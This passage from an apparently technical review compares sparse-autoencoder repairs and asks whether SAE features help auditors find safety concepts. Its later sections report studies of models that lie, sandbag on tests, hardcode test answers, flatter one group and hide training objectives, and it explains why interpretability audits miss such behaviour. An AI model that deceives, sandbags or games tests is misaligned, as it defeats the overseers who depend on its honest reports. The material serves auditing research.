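| News topic | 70.5% | 73.6% | 73.5% |
| Sentiment of a review | 91.5% | 92.4% | 88.0% |

Languages, code and professions account for nearly all the improvement. Results on sentiment got worse only when each feature had its own exponent. Naihin and Stambler suggest that vector length carries some information about sentiment, and their other results fit this. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 79.5% in a variant whose feature activations carried no length information.

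The gain was only 3.4 points on Gemma-2-2B. In shorter runs on Qwen3 models, it averaged 5.3 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 11.7 at 4 billion and 9.2 at 8 billion. Dictionary size mattered little, with an average gain of 9.4 points for dictionaries with four times as many features as coordinates and 7.9 for those with sixteen times as many.

The ordinary SAE in the main comparison was also a weak baseline. An ordinary SAE with per-token TopK reached 73.1% with a tenth of the training, even though most of its features were dead. Ordinary BatchTopK SAEs trained on 50 million tokens scored 53.0% in one experiment and 69.4% in another, although both used the same layer and dictionary size. Cosine scoring did better in every comparison on Qwen3-8B, but the size of its advantage depended heavily on the baseline.

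Cosine scoring did not make typical features easier to interpret. In every dictionary Naihin and Stambler compared, a language model could describe about a fifth of these features well enough to predict when they fired.

The features did separate concepts more cleanly. The researchers deleted the features most useful for detecting a concept and measured the ratio of the effect on that concept to the side effects on others. As they deleted more features, this ratio rose from 8.4 to 21.8 in the cosine-scored SAE and fell from 5.6 to 1.4 in the ordinary one. They could remove the target concept with either SAE, but doing so with the ordinary one disrupted other concepts far more.

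### Missing features or distorted scores?

Naihin and Stambler conclude that the ordinary SAE never learns most of the features that produce the gain. They base this on the 8,661 ordinary features that matched a feature in the cosine-scored dictionary, with a cosine above 0.7 between their directions and a correlation of at least 0.7 between their activations.

When they repeated the probing with matched features only, the gap between the dictionaries in this run shrank from 14.9 points to 2.0. They attribute those 2.0 points to cleaner encoding of shared concepts and the other 12.9, about 87% of the gain, to discovery, meaning features that the ordinary dictionary lacks.

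The matching rule makes this result hard to interpret. Suppose both dictionaries have a feature pointing in the same direction for French text, but the ordinary dictionary's feature also fires on long activation vectors that have little to do with French. The two features' activations would then be poorly correlated, so the features would count as unmatched. The cosine-scored feature would give higher probing accuracy, and the analysis would count the whole difference as discovery, although both SAEs had learned the direction. Matched features have similar activations by definition, so they should give similar accuracies.

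The amount of overlap also depends on the rule for matching features. Naihin and Stambler matched 73–78% of features when they only required two features to be each other's nearest neighbour, but 6–17% under a much stricter rule. A feature can also lack a match only because the SAEs started from different random weights. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that, with limited training, an SAE's reconstruction can look finished while its decoder directions are barely more similar between random starts than random directions would be.

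The score-swapping experiment tests the claim more directly because it doesn't change the learned weights. Switching an ordinary dictionary to cosine scores closed about 96% of the accuracy gap. The experiment used only 50 million training tokens, so longer training could produce real differences in what the SAEs learn.

In the run broken down above, the lead of the cosine-scored SAE with an exponent per feature shrank as probes used more features, from 14.8 points with one feature to 12.2 with two and 9.4 with five. In overall probing accuracy, presumably with every feature available, it led by only 1.5 points, at 95.9% against 94.4%. The ordinary dictionary preserves most of the information about these concepts but spreads it over more features.

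This is still a loss for an auditor who reads features one at a time, but it may be easier to fix than a missing feature. The auditor could rank an existing dictionary's features by cosine score without retraining it. Switching to cosine scores makes the reconstruction less accurate, so this works only if the auditor doesn't also need an accurate one.

### Whitening

Sarawatula and Klindt found that whitening improved single-feature accuracy by 5.5 percentage points (about 7% in relative terms) for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. They averaged over two models, two dictionary sizes and several sparsity levels, so the gain doesn't depend on a single run.

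They also measured disentanglement, which is how well an SAE keeps different concepts in separate features. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male. It measures how much of the bias disappears after deleting the features most associated with gender. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the features for one category and checks whether the classifier for that category loses more accuracy than the others.

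| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

The ReLU gains were 54% and 372%, but the starting values were low. Even after whitening, the ReLU SAEs scored below the unwhitened TopK SAEs on both measures. The changes for TopK were not statistically significant.

Neither SCR nor TPP reliably measures quality. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tested them on artificial activations with known concepts. A perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs when ten features were deleted, which is SCR's standard setting. TPP scores with ten deleted features had no correlation with how closely the learned directions matched the true ones. On a real language model, both scores fell during training when 500 features were deleted, so less-trained SAEs scored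 higher. The paper recommends using neither measure, which leaves the probing result as the main evidence for whitening.

That result doesn't show that outliers were the cause. Whitening rescales every direction, so the gain could come from making faint directions easier to learn, shrinking the dominant one, or both. Delisle and Tan removed only the dominant direction (PC1) in the same two models, and single-feature accuracy fell by 0.1 points in Pythia-160M and 0.7 in Gemma-2-2B. They used different tasks, but the drop suggests that rescaling the other directions matters more than shrinking the dominant one.

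### Mean-centring

Mean-centring provides the clearest evidence that a repair changes what an SAE learns. Simon and colleagues compared SAE features with 187 biological concepts from a protein database. They counted a concept as found if at least one feature detected it with an F1 score above 0.7.

| Features in the dictionary | Concepts found, ordinary | Concepts found, centred |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
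| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centred dictionary found more concepts than an ordinary one four times its size, and dead features may not explain all of the difference. If about 75% of the largest ordinary dictionary was dead, as in the main training runs on this layer, it still had about 2,000 live features. The smallest centred dictionary could have no more than that, yet the ordinary one found 27 fewer concepts. Its live features were probably also less specific, because a constant offset favours features that fire on almost every input.

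Simon and colleagues also planted known directions in artificial activations and measured how closely the learned features matched them. The average best cosine similarity was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without it.

But both tests used activations with severe constant offsets. Outlier severity, $\gamma$, was about 8 in the protein model's layer and 40 in the artificial data, compared with less than 1 in GPT-2. Centring changed little in GPT-2 and Pythia, where few features were dead to begin with. These results show that an offset can prevent an SAE from learning concepts, but they give little reason to expect centring to help as much in a language model.

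### PC1 removal

Delisle and Tan tested PC1 removal on four text classification tasks: sentiment in film reviews, sentiment in Amazon reviews, news topics and emotions. They trained five ordinary and five repaired SAEs for each of eight language models. With 20 features, the change in average accuracy ranged from −0.3 to +1.0 percentage points. With one feature, it ranged from −2.6 in GPT-2 to +1.8 in Qwen-2.5-7B, with no consistent direction.

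Removing PC1 reduced the Qwen SAE's content error by about a third, but accuracy with 20 features rose by only 0.4 points, so the extra variance the SAE captured contained little that helped with these tasks. The tested concepts don't lie along PC1 either. Classifiers trained on the full activations lost less than 0.2 points in every model when PC1 was removed, and classifiers that used only PC1 did little better than guessing.

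Removing PC1 did change the features at the top of the importance ranking. Delisle and Tan had one language model describe each feature. Another then used the description to tell passages where the feature fired from random ones where it did not. The table shows the results when Qwen2.5-32B wrote the descriptions. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Top 100, ordinary | Top 100, PC1 removed | Random 100, ordinary | Random 100, PC1 removed |
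|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

In the first three models, the predictability of the top features rose from near chance to almost that of random features, while the random features hardly changed. The improvement was smaller when the two language models swapped roles. In Llama, the top features became less predictable. One likely reason is that Llama's PC1 features fire almost only on the first token, a pattern that is easy to describe.

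A grammar task shows that useful features can be present in the dictionary but missing from the ranking. Delisle and Tan took pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. They picked five features from the top 50 and copied their activations from one sentence to the other. They counted an edit as successful if it made the model switch between "is" and "are", and if the model did not switch when the activations came from a sentence in which only another noun had changed.

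| Model | Ordinary top 50 | Same dictionary, PC1-aligned features excluded | SAE trained without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

Excluding PC1-aligned features from the ranking worked about as well as retraining. The ordinary SAEs had therefore already learned features for grammatical number, but features that rebuild PC1 had ranked above them and kept them out of the top 50. On a second task, identifying which of two people receives something, excluding PC1-aligned features raised GPT-2's success rate from 0.4% to 12.3%. No other model exceeded 3.3% with either method.

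### Why cosine scoring gained so much more

Several differences between the experiments could explain why cosine scoring gained 14.6 points and PC1 removal almost none. The number of features given to the classifier doesn't explain the gap, because PC1 removal brought no consistent gain with one feature or with twenty. Dictionary size is also an unlikely explanation, because Delisle and Tan used four times as many features as coordinates, and cosine scoring had a large advantage at that size.

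The choice of tasks matters much more, and most of the apparent conflict disappears when the comparison is limited to similar tasks. Cosine scoring gained most on languages, code and professions, but Delisle and Tan tested only sentiment, emotion and topic. On the three comparable tasks in the cosine experiments, the average gain was 1.4 points with a shared exponent and zero with a separate exponent for each feature.

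The model matters too. On Gemma-2-2B, which both teams tested, cosine scoring gained 3.4 points and PC1 removal lost 0.7 with one feature. The sparsity rule probably explains some of the remaining difference. Delisle and Tan used per-token TopK for these tests, and in the direct comparison cosine scoring had a smaller advantage under that rule than under BatchTopK.

The amount of training data is harder to rule out. Delisle and Tan trained on 5 million distinct tokens, a hundredth of the amount used for the main cosine result. Cosine scoring already had a clear advantage after 50 million tokens, but Naihin and Stambler don't report the same probing comparison at 5 million.

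PC1 removal also takes out only one direction, while cosine scoring reduces the effect of activation length on every token. Activations can still differ in length after PC1 removal, which would cause trouble for a classifier with a single cutoff. This may explain why the two repairs gave different results, but the existing data can't separate this effect from the choice of tasks. A direct test would apply each repair to the same model, with the same sparsity rule and training data, and probe for the same concepts.

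### Is sparse probing the right test?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* ran the standard single-feature test repeatedly on one fixed SAE and found that two single runs must differ by about 3.5 percentage points before the difference is reliable. The main cosine result is far above that threshold. The gain on Gemma-2-2B is close to it, although Naihin and Stambler report an uncertainty of only 0.3 points for that comparison. The single-feature changes from PC1 removal are all below the threshold, but they come from different tasks and are averaged over five SAEs, so it is only a rough guide for them.

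Differences between training runs add more uncertainty. In the audit's comparison of four similar SAE designs, each trained from three random starts, a different design scored best on the single-feature test for each start. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe current language-model benchmarks as too noisy to tell improved SAE designs apart. *SAEBench* (2025), the benchmark suite that supplied most of these tests, recommends combining several kinds of measure because no single one is ideal.

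The audit also used artificial data to test whether an SAE's single-feature probing accuracy reflects how well it recovered the true directions. The rank correlation between the two was 0.70, but it fell to 0.48 when the label combined several concepts, as "the letter L" combines a capital and a small letter. An SAE with separate features for capital and small L would do badly on a single-feature test for "the letter L", even though it had learned both concepts. Combined labels could also partly explain the low single-feature accuracy on programming languages.

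With 16 features, the test had the opposite problem, because almost every trained SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on simple concepts even though the average similarity between their features and the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The most reliable version of the test uses 113 datasets and can detect differences of about 0.4 points with one feature. These studies don't report results from that version for any of the four repairs.

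Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, raised a more basic objection after other researchers found that SAE-based classifiers did worse than classifiers trained on raw activations, including at detecting harmful intent. He argued that even a perfect and complete dictionary might not produce classifiers that generalise much better, so such tests are weak evidence of whether an SAE represents concepts cleanly or completely. The reply was that a large gap still counts against SAEs, because it suggests that they failed to find the right concept, unless harmful intent isn't a single concept inside the model.

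This objection is weaker when comparing two SAEs, since both face the same disadvantage against raw activations. It still limits what a high score can show. Probing tests whether a dictionary has a feature for a concept that someone has already labelled, so it cannot count concepts that nobody thought to label. Finding those concepts is one of the main reasons to use an SAE in an audit.

The labelled concepts in these experiments are also easy to find. The language of a text affects almost every word, and topic and sentiment usually run through a whole passage. Delisle and Tan averaged each feature's activations over up to 64 tokens before classifying, which favours concepts that persist. A feature that fires with strength 1 on a single token out of 64 would average only 0.016. They also drew similar numbers of examples from each class where they could, so the test hardly covered rare concepts.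 None of the before-and-after comparisons included deception, harmful intent or a hidden preference like the one in Secret Loyalty.

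## Are safety-relevant concepts faint?

Extreme values are a problem for an audit mainly if the model represents the relevant concepts weakly, because a strong concept would still be detectable despite most of the distortions described so far. But whether a concept counts as weak can depend on how its strength is measured.

One measure is the share of variance along the concept's direction $u$, which has length 1:

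$$\text{share}(u) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma\, u}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ is their total variance. Another measure is how much the concept adds along $u$ when it is present:

$$s = \mathbb{E}[u \cdot x \mid \text{present}] - \mathbb{E}[u \cdot x \mid \text{absent}]$$

For someone reading a list of features, what counts is the rank of the concept's feature among those active on the token.

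Suppose activation vectors have a length of about 100 and a mean near zero, and a sparse autoencoder reconstructs each vector from 64 features of similar strength. Each feature then has a strength of about 12.

| | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens where it is present | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Size when present | 20 | 1 |
| Share of total variance | 0.0004% | 0.0025% |
| Rank when present | near the top | far below the top 64 |

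TopK would keep the rare concept A and drop the faint concept B, even though B has six times as much variance.

Outliers also affect the share of variance directly. Leaving a dominant direction out of the total raises every other direction's share without making any concept stronger.

How easily a classifier can read a concept is a different matter again. Researchers usually report this as AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing. If everything else along $u$ varies normally with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

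$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{s}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

With $s = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.02$, the AUROC is 0.9998, even if the whole vector has a length of 100. A nearly perfect classifier therefore doesn't show that a concept is strong.

### Variance and importance

A faint concept matters little to an auditor if it has little effect on what the model does. Research on compressing models suggests that a concept's size in the activations is a poor guide to its effect. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, kept only the highest-variance directions of GPT-2's activations in blocks 3 to 8 and measured how well the model still predicted text.

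| Directions kept, of 768 | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 | 100% | 47 |

The first token's huge vector supplies most of GPT-2's variance, so keeping 95% of the total may preserve little besides that token. This makes the first rows less surprising. The third row is more informative. If the dominant direction holds 90–97% of the variance, the missing 0.1% is only about 1–3% of the variance outside that direction, yet losing it tripled perplexity.

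In Mistral 7B, Salfati compared the 128 highest-variance directions after block 15 with the 128 that best predicted the final block's output. The two sets overlapped by 4%, compared with about 3% for two random sets of that size in 4,096 dimensions, so a direction's variance is almost no help in telling whether it belongs to the predictive set. This is partly because canonical correlation analysis, the method used to find the predictive directions, largely ignores scale.

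These results make it risky to assume that a low-variance concept is unimportant. The experiments didn't test any safety concepts, so they don't show that those concepts have low variance. They also don't show that one low-variance direction has a large effect alone. Salfati defines importance as variance multiplied by sensitivity, and found that GPT-2 was about equally sensitive to small disturbances in every direction. By this measure, each low-variance direction matters little, and the damage in the table comes from removing hundreds of them together. But this sensitivity is an average over ordinary text. A concept that appears on one token in 10,000 could determine the model's answer there and barely change the average.

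### How strongly models represent alignment concepts

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on safety concepts. It defines 1,036 pairs of opposites related to alignment, such as genuine goal pursuit and reward hacking. The pairs cover deception, AI self-preservation, sleeper agents and resistance to jailbreaks, among other subjects. Two language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, with the same characters and situation on both sides. Each pair's concept vector is the difference between a model's average activations on the two sets of stories. The averages skip the first 50 tokens of each story, so the extreme values on the first token don't affect them.

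In Qwen3-8B, 64 of these vectors varied more across the tokens of 32 new stories than random directions did. To test how the MLPs respond to this variation, Scherbakov and colleagues pushed an MLP's input slightly along a direction and measured how much its output moved the same way. At block 10, the median response was −0.34 times the push for random directions, −0.19 for concept vectors and about −0.08 for the dominant directions. The MLP therefore shrinks concept vectors less than random directions. In the middle blocks, it responds almost identically to concept vectors and to principal directions of similar variance.

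This counts against the idea that alignment concepts are unusually faint, but the baseline for comparison is low. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions accounts for 0.024% of the total variance on average, so a concept could account for several times as much and still be hard to notice.

The concept vectors also overlap heavily. For the median concept, six shared directions account for about two-thirds of the vector's squared length, and the largest mostly separates positive from negative. Much of the variation along a vector for honesty and deception could therefore come from the general tone of the text. The part specific to deception might be much fainter than the whole vector.

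Another of their measurements gives a rough idea of absolute strength. They built each vector twice from separate samples of $N$ stories per side and compared the two directions. If $v$ is the true difference and $\tau$ is the squared length of the random variation between two single stories, the expected cosine is approximately

$$c(N) \approx \frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2 + \tau/N}$$

With eight stories per side, the median cosine was 0.39–0.47 across three models, which implies that $\tau$ is 9 to 12.5 times $\|v\|^2$. The formula then predicts 0.91–0.93 for 128 stories per side, which matches the observed values. With one story per side, the concept therefore accounts for about 7–10% of the squared difference between their average activations, which is far from faint. However, the writers had instructions to express the concept throughout each story, and averaging over hundreds of tokens cancels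 much of the other variation. A subtle preference that appears in only a few words would contribute much less.

Some of the concepts that auditors care about most are also fainter than the median suggests. In every model, truthfulness/lying, loyalty/betrayal, and goal alignment/goal misgeneralization were among the slowest 5% of pairs to settle on a stable direction. A pair settles slowly when its two sides differ little compared with the variation between stories. Pairs whose two sides used similar words were generally slower, which makes sense for lying, since a convincing lie is worded much like an honest statement.

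Size is also a poor guide to the influence of safety concepts, at least in Qwen3-8B. Scherbakov and colleagues attacked the model with optimized jailbreak suffixes, then pushed the activation at the last input token toward the safe side of five concept vectors, one at a time. A push a quarter as long as the activation vector lowered the average harmfulness score of the answers from 0.527 to 0.215, while random pushes of the same length lowered it only to 0.482. The effect was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B and slight in Gemma-2-9B, where few attacks had worked even without a push.

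### Safety signals in activations and in SAE features

If a classifier can detect a concept from the raw activations but not from the SAE's features, the SAE has lost information about that concept. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, made this comparison for lies told by Gemma-2-27B, using layer 31 activations and a *Gemma Scope* SAE with 131,072 features. They trained classifiers on a separate collection of lies, then on part of each test set.

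| Type of lie | Trained on other lies: activations | SAE features | Trained on the same type: activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

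The figures are AUROC, and the "other lies" columns use logistic regression. Most classifiers in those columns did no better than guessing on either SAE features or raw activations, so they are little evidence of what the SAE lost. The classifiers trained on the same type of lie are more useful, and they scored nearly the same on both inputs. The gender test is the closest to an audit for a hidden preference, because it uses models given extra training to know something and conceal it. The SAE features preserved that information as well as the raw activations did.

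But this test made the signal easy to find. After each answer, Moustafa and colleagues added a question about whether the last response had been deceptive, filled in "No", and read the activations at the final token. This question probably made the concept of deception stronger than it was during the lie. The classifier could also combine any number of features, so the result doesn't show that any single feature represents deception.

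Broader tests found a small but persistent disadvantage for SAE features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding a classifier based on Gemma-2-9B SAE features improved on a set of five ordinary types of classifier. It used 113 classification tasks, not chosen for their relevance to safety. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE classifier scored best in validation on 14 tasks, but including it slightly lowered average test performance. Including it didn't help on average with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. On eight tasks where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, the SAE classifier often did worse than logistic regression on the activations.

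Dictionary size made little difference, but dictionaries with more active features per token gave better classifiers, as one would expect if the sparsity rule removes weak but useful features. On two of the three shifted tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues examined closely, part of the gap arose because the classifier relied on misleading features when a better one was available. Dropping features whose descriptions looked irrelevant raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on those tasks. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, an informal post about the same research, Subhash and Josh add that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on such tasks.

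Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the clearest loss of a safety signal in 2025, when they tested how well harmful intent could be detected. They trained classifiers on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, then tested them on new datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks. They also made some harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking only for synonyms of the words in a dangerous prompt.

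A linear classifier on the raw activations reached an AUROC of about 0.999 on the new data, while the best single SAE feature did much worse. Combining five or more features closed most of the gap on familiar data, but a gap remained on the new jailbreaks.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the SAE's reconstruction, which includes the contributions of all active features. It scored only 0.002 lower than the classifier on raw activations on familiar data, but 0.048 lower on new data. There, it ranked about 50 in every 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless requests in the wrong order, compared with about one in 1,000 for the raw activations. Some of the information that generalises best was therefore in the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Other researchers have also found refusal-related signal in that part.

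Training the SAE further on chat data reduced the loss to 0.039 and closed about half the overall gap between SAE features and raw activations. This fits the idea that safety-relevant concepts are too rare in general web text for an SAE to learn well. It doesn't rule out faintness, because a concept that is both rare and faint would also benefit from training on chat data. Smith and colleagues also consider that harmful intent may not be a single concept inside the model.

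### Deception features that stay silent

An auditor without labelled examples can't train these classifiers and would probably start by searching the dictionary for features with relevant descriptions. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in a game where the model secretly leads one side and the other players ask which side it is on. All 38 models they tried lied at least once.

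They then examined *Gemma Scope* features while Gemma 2 was lying. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" did not activate in most examples. Only one feature, labelled "secrecy in interactions", activated reliably. The game's instructions repeatedly mention secret roles, so that feature may have responded to the subject of the game rather than to the lie.

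Mislabelling explains the result at least as well as the idea that the model represents its own deception too faintly for the SAE to detect. A language model writes each feature's label from passages where the feature fires, so a feature that fires on stories of betrayal gets a label about deception even if it only tracks deception as a topic. There is no reason to expect such a feature to fire when a model falsely claims to belong to the other side, because that claim doesn't mention deception.

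DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be wrong. They also adjusted more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B. None of the adjustments stopped the model from lying, although the same method did stop it from mentioning bananas. We would also expect this result if the features concern deception as a topic. To show that the signal was present but too faint, we would need both a classifier on the raw activations and the features' scores before selection.

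A second experiment, on insider trading, compared all features without relying on labels. The overall feature patterns differed between responses that made an illegal trade and responses that refused. But in the smaller of the two models, the features that differed most represented securities regulation, financial transactions, trading code and quantities in structured data. These features relate to the content of a trade, so the patterns could differ even if no feature represented deception.

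### No measured link to outliers

None of the studies cited here connects a lost safety signal to extreme activations, and Smith and colleagues don't include them among their explanations. Extreme activations are also unlikely to be the primary cause in the main comparisons. A dominant direction distorts the reported error only moderately in the *Gemma Scope* dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B, and hardly at all in Llama Scope. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results with Llama Scope, so SAE features fell short of raw activations even where a dominant direction had little influence. Differences in vector length could still contribute, but cosine scoring helped only slightly on Gemma-2-2B.

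Outliers and safety signals might occur on the same tokens. In Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues found that from block 7 onward, concepts stood out most clearly on punctuation. At block 22, the signal-to-noise ratio was 2.16 on punctuation and 1.64 on content words. Smith and colleagues found that reading harmful intent from only the marker that ends the user's turn worked about as well as their best method. Massive activations can fall on the same kinds of token, so a filter on vector length could discard the tokens where these concepts are easiest to read. Whether it does depends on the length of the vectors at those particular tokens, which neither set of results establishes.

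None of these studies compares how strongly models represent safety concepts with and without outliers. Researchers could make that comparison using the models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained with and without very large activations.

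## What an audit loses when a feature is missing or ranked low

An audit can fail even when the dictionary contains the right feature, because the auditor reads only a small part of what the SAE produces. The auditor chooses prompts, records the model's activations and encodes them with the SAE. They then rank the active features, read the descriptions of the top ones, form a hypothesis and test it. The table shows these steps in the SAE tool that Sheshadri and colleagues built for *AuditBench*.

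| Step | Choice in *AuditBench* | Where activation size matters |
|---|---|---|
| Choose prompts | 50 fixed, general prompts | It doesn't, but a concept that no prompt evokes leaves nothing to find |
| Record activations | Layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, every token | A concept can be strong at one layer or token and faint at another |
| Encode | A public SAE for the original Llama model | The sparsity rule removes low scores |
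| Rank | The 50 strongest features on each token | Strength alone decides the order |
| Filter | A language model removes features about syntax, then tokens whose features share no theme | A lone relevant feature can disappear along with its unrelated neighbours |
| Form hypotheses | An AI agent reads the remaining descriptions | Features that recur on many tokens are easier to notice |
| Test | The agent questions the model | It doesn't |

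With 30-token prompts, the ranking step would still return 75,000 entries, but its cutoff on each token can exclude faint features. It omits a feature that ranks 51st on every token of every prompt but includes one that ranks tenth on a single token.

The researchers' measure of informativeness also favoured widespread signals, because it counted a tool as informative about a model only if at least 10% of the tool's outputs gave strong evidence of the hidden behaviour. A revealing feature that appeared on only one token in 50 would fail that test, even if a careful reader would have spotted it.

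### Missing evidence and unused evidence

The *AuditBench* models cover 14 hidden behaviours, with four training variants of each. The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, worked until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access. The best tools, which had a second model generate many varied prompts, raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. SAEs helped little on any of the four kinds of model.

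SAEs did seem to help the agent find one behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation in discussions of specific laws. In one variant, the agent found it in 8 of 16 runs with the SAE and 1 of 16 without. The SAE returned features about AI governance and criticism of government systems, which led the agent to ask about AI policy.

This success may overstate how much the SAE helps. Even if the SAE made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur in about one comparison in 130, and Sheshadri and colleagues tested 56 models. This model was also one of the 12 they had used to develop their tools. The relevant features make luck less likely as an explanation. However, other tools did better on the same model. Runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activation vectors, succeeded 14 times out of 16.

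The SAE also produced relevant evidence for a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. One feature's description was "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never looked for hardcoded answers. Repairing the dictionary would not have helped, because it already had a related feature, which the SAE selected and which passed both the ranking and the filters.

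In a third behaviour, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. None of the tools for inspecting the model's internals helped, probably because the behaviour left no trace for them to detect. That would be expected if the fixed prompts never mentioned an Anthropic researcher.

These cases show that audits can fail for reasons unrelated to extreme activations, but not how often each reason applies. Counting the missing features would require testing the failed runs with labelled examples of each behaviour. Dead features probably don't explain many failures, because only about 5.5% of the features in Goodfire's public SAE for this layer are dead.

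Lowering the cutoff would show the agent more faint features, but it would also add noise, which could make the audit less successful. Sheshadri and colleagues found that noisy tools can distract an agent from questions that would have worked. On the models trained most strongly against admitting their behaviour, access to tools that read internals lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average.

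Human auditors have had more success. In a 2025 auditing game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the reward model used to train it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting active SAE features, among other techniques. The game doesn't show how much the SAE helped, because the teams also differed in their access to data.

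### Suspicious features in the sandbagging games

A sandbagging model hides its abilities during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which were designed to underperform on some tests. A second team had to identify those two. It classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase, and two after it was allowed to train the models.

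The second team didn't use SAEs. After the game, the researchers applied Goodfire's SAE to the two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, both of which came from Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows how many of 100 harmless instructions had each feature among their ten strongest.

| Feature description | Original Llama | Cedar | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a programming error and its solution | 6 or fewer | 100 | 9 |
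| Careful language with hedging | 6 or fewer | 68 | 99 |
| The assistant should reject the request | 6 or fewer | 11 or fewer | 60 |
| Indonesian and Malay grammatical particles | 6 or fewer | 81 | 35 |

The first three features could have raised suspicion, since they suggest errors, caution and refusal on instructions that called for none of these. But the fourth has no obvious connection to sandbagging, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance which odd features matter. The first team had also given its models harmless but distracting habits, and features for some of Oak's habits ranked near the top.

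The feature "the assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information" is potentially more specific, but it never reached the list of top features. The list ranked features by strength, and this one's overall level in Cedar was unremarkable. On ordinary instructions it was lower than in the original Llama. But it rose more sharply between ordinary instructions and the tests in Cedar than it did in the original Llama, or in Cedar after a password had unlocked its full ability, so comparing the two sets of prompts across the two models revealed it.

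Even so, the feature was weak evidence, because its strength matched the amount of sandbagging only loosely, and in Oak it was about equally active with and without the password. The second team also couldn't have made the comparison during the game, because it had no access to the original or unlocked models.

Taylor and colleagues were "largely divided" on whether SAEs would have helped, partly because of the risk of false alarms. On the tests, the strongest feature in the original Llama was about explaining why it could not fulfil an unethical request, although that model never explicitly refused. An auditor could easily have taken this as a sign of sandbagging. The researchers also knew which models were sandbagging when they looked, and they didn't analyse the three that weren't, so they couldn't estimate a false-alarm rate.

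### Ranking by difference

Ranking features by raw activation strength remains common outside auditing benchmarks. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses the feature with the highest average activation over all prompts as the "anchor" for each model family. If the activations have a constant offset or a dominant direction, that feature may fire on almost everything.

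An auditor who has an earlier version of the model can rank features by how much they changed:

$$\Delta_i = \bar z_i^{\text{after}} - \bar z_i^{\text{before}}$$

Here $\bar z_i$ is the average activation of feature $i$ over the same prompts, before and after training. Suppose a feature that tracks vector length averages 50 in both versions, while a feature for deception rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The length feature is more than 50 times as strong, but the deception feature ranks higher by difference, with a score of 0.8 compared to 0. Comparing two sets of prompts within one model works the same way, because features that are equally strong in both sets cancel.

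The cancellation is rarely perfect. If training shifts the large feature by 2%, its difference is 1.0 and it ranks first again. Dividing each difference by its standard error reduces this problem when the large feature varies a lot between prompts.

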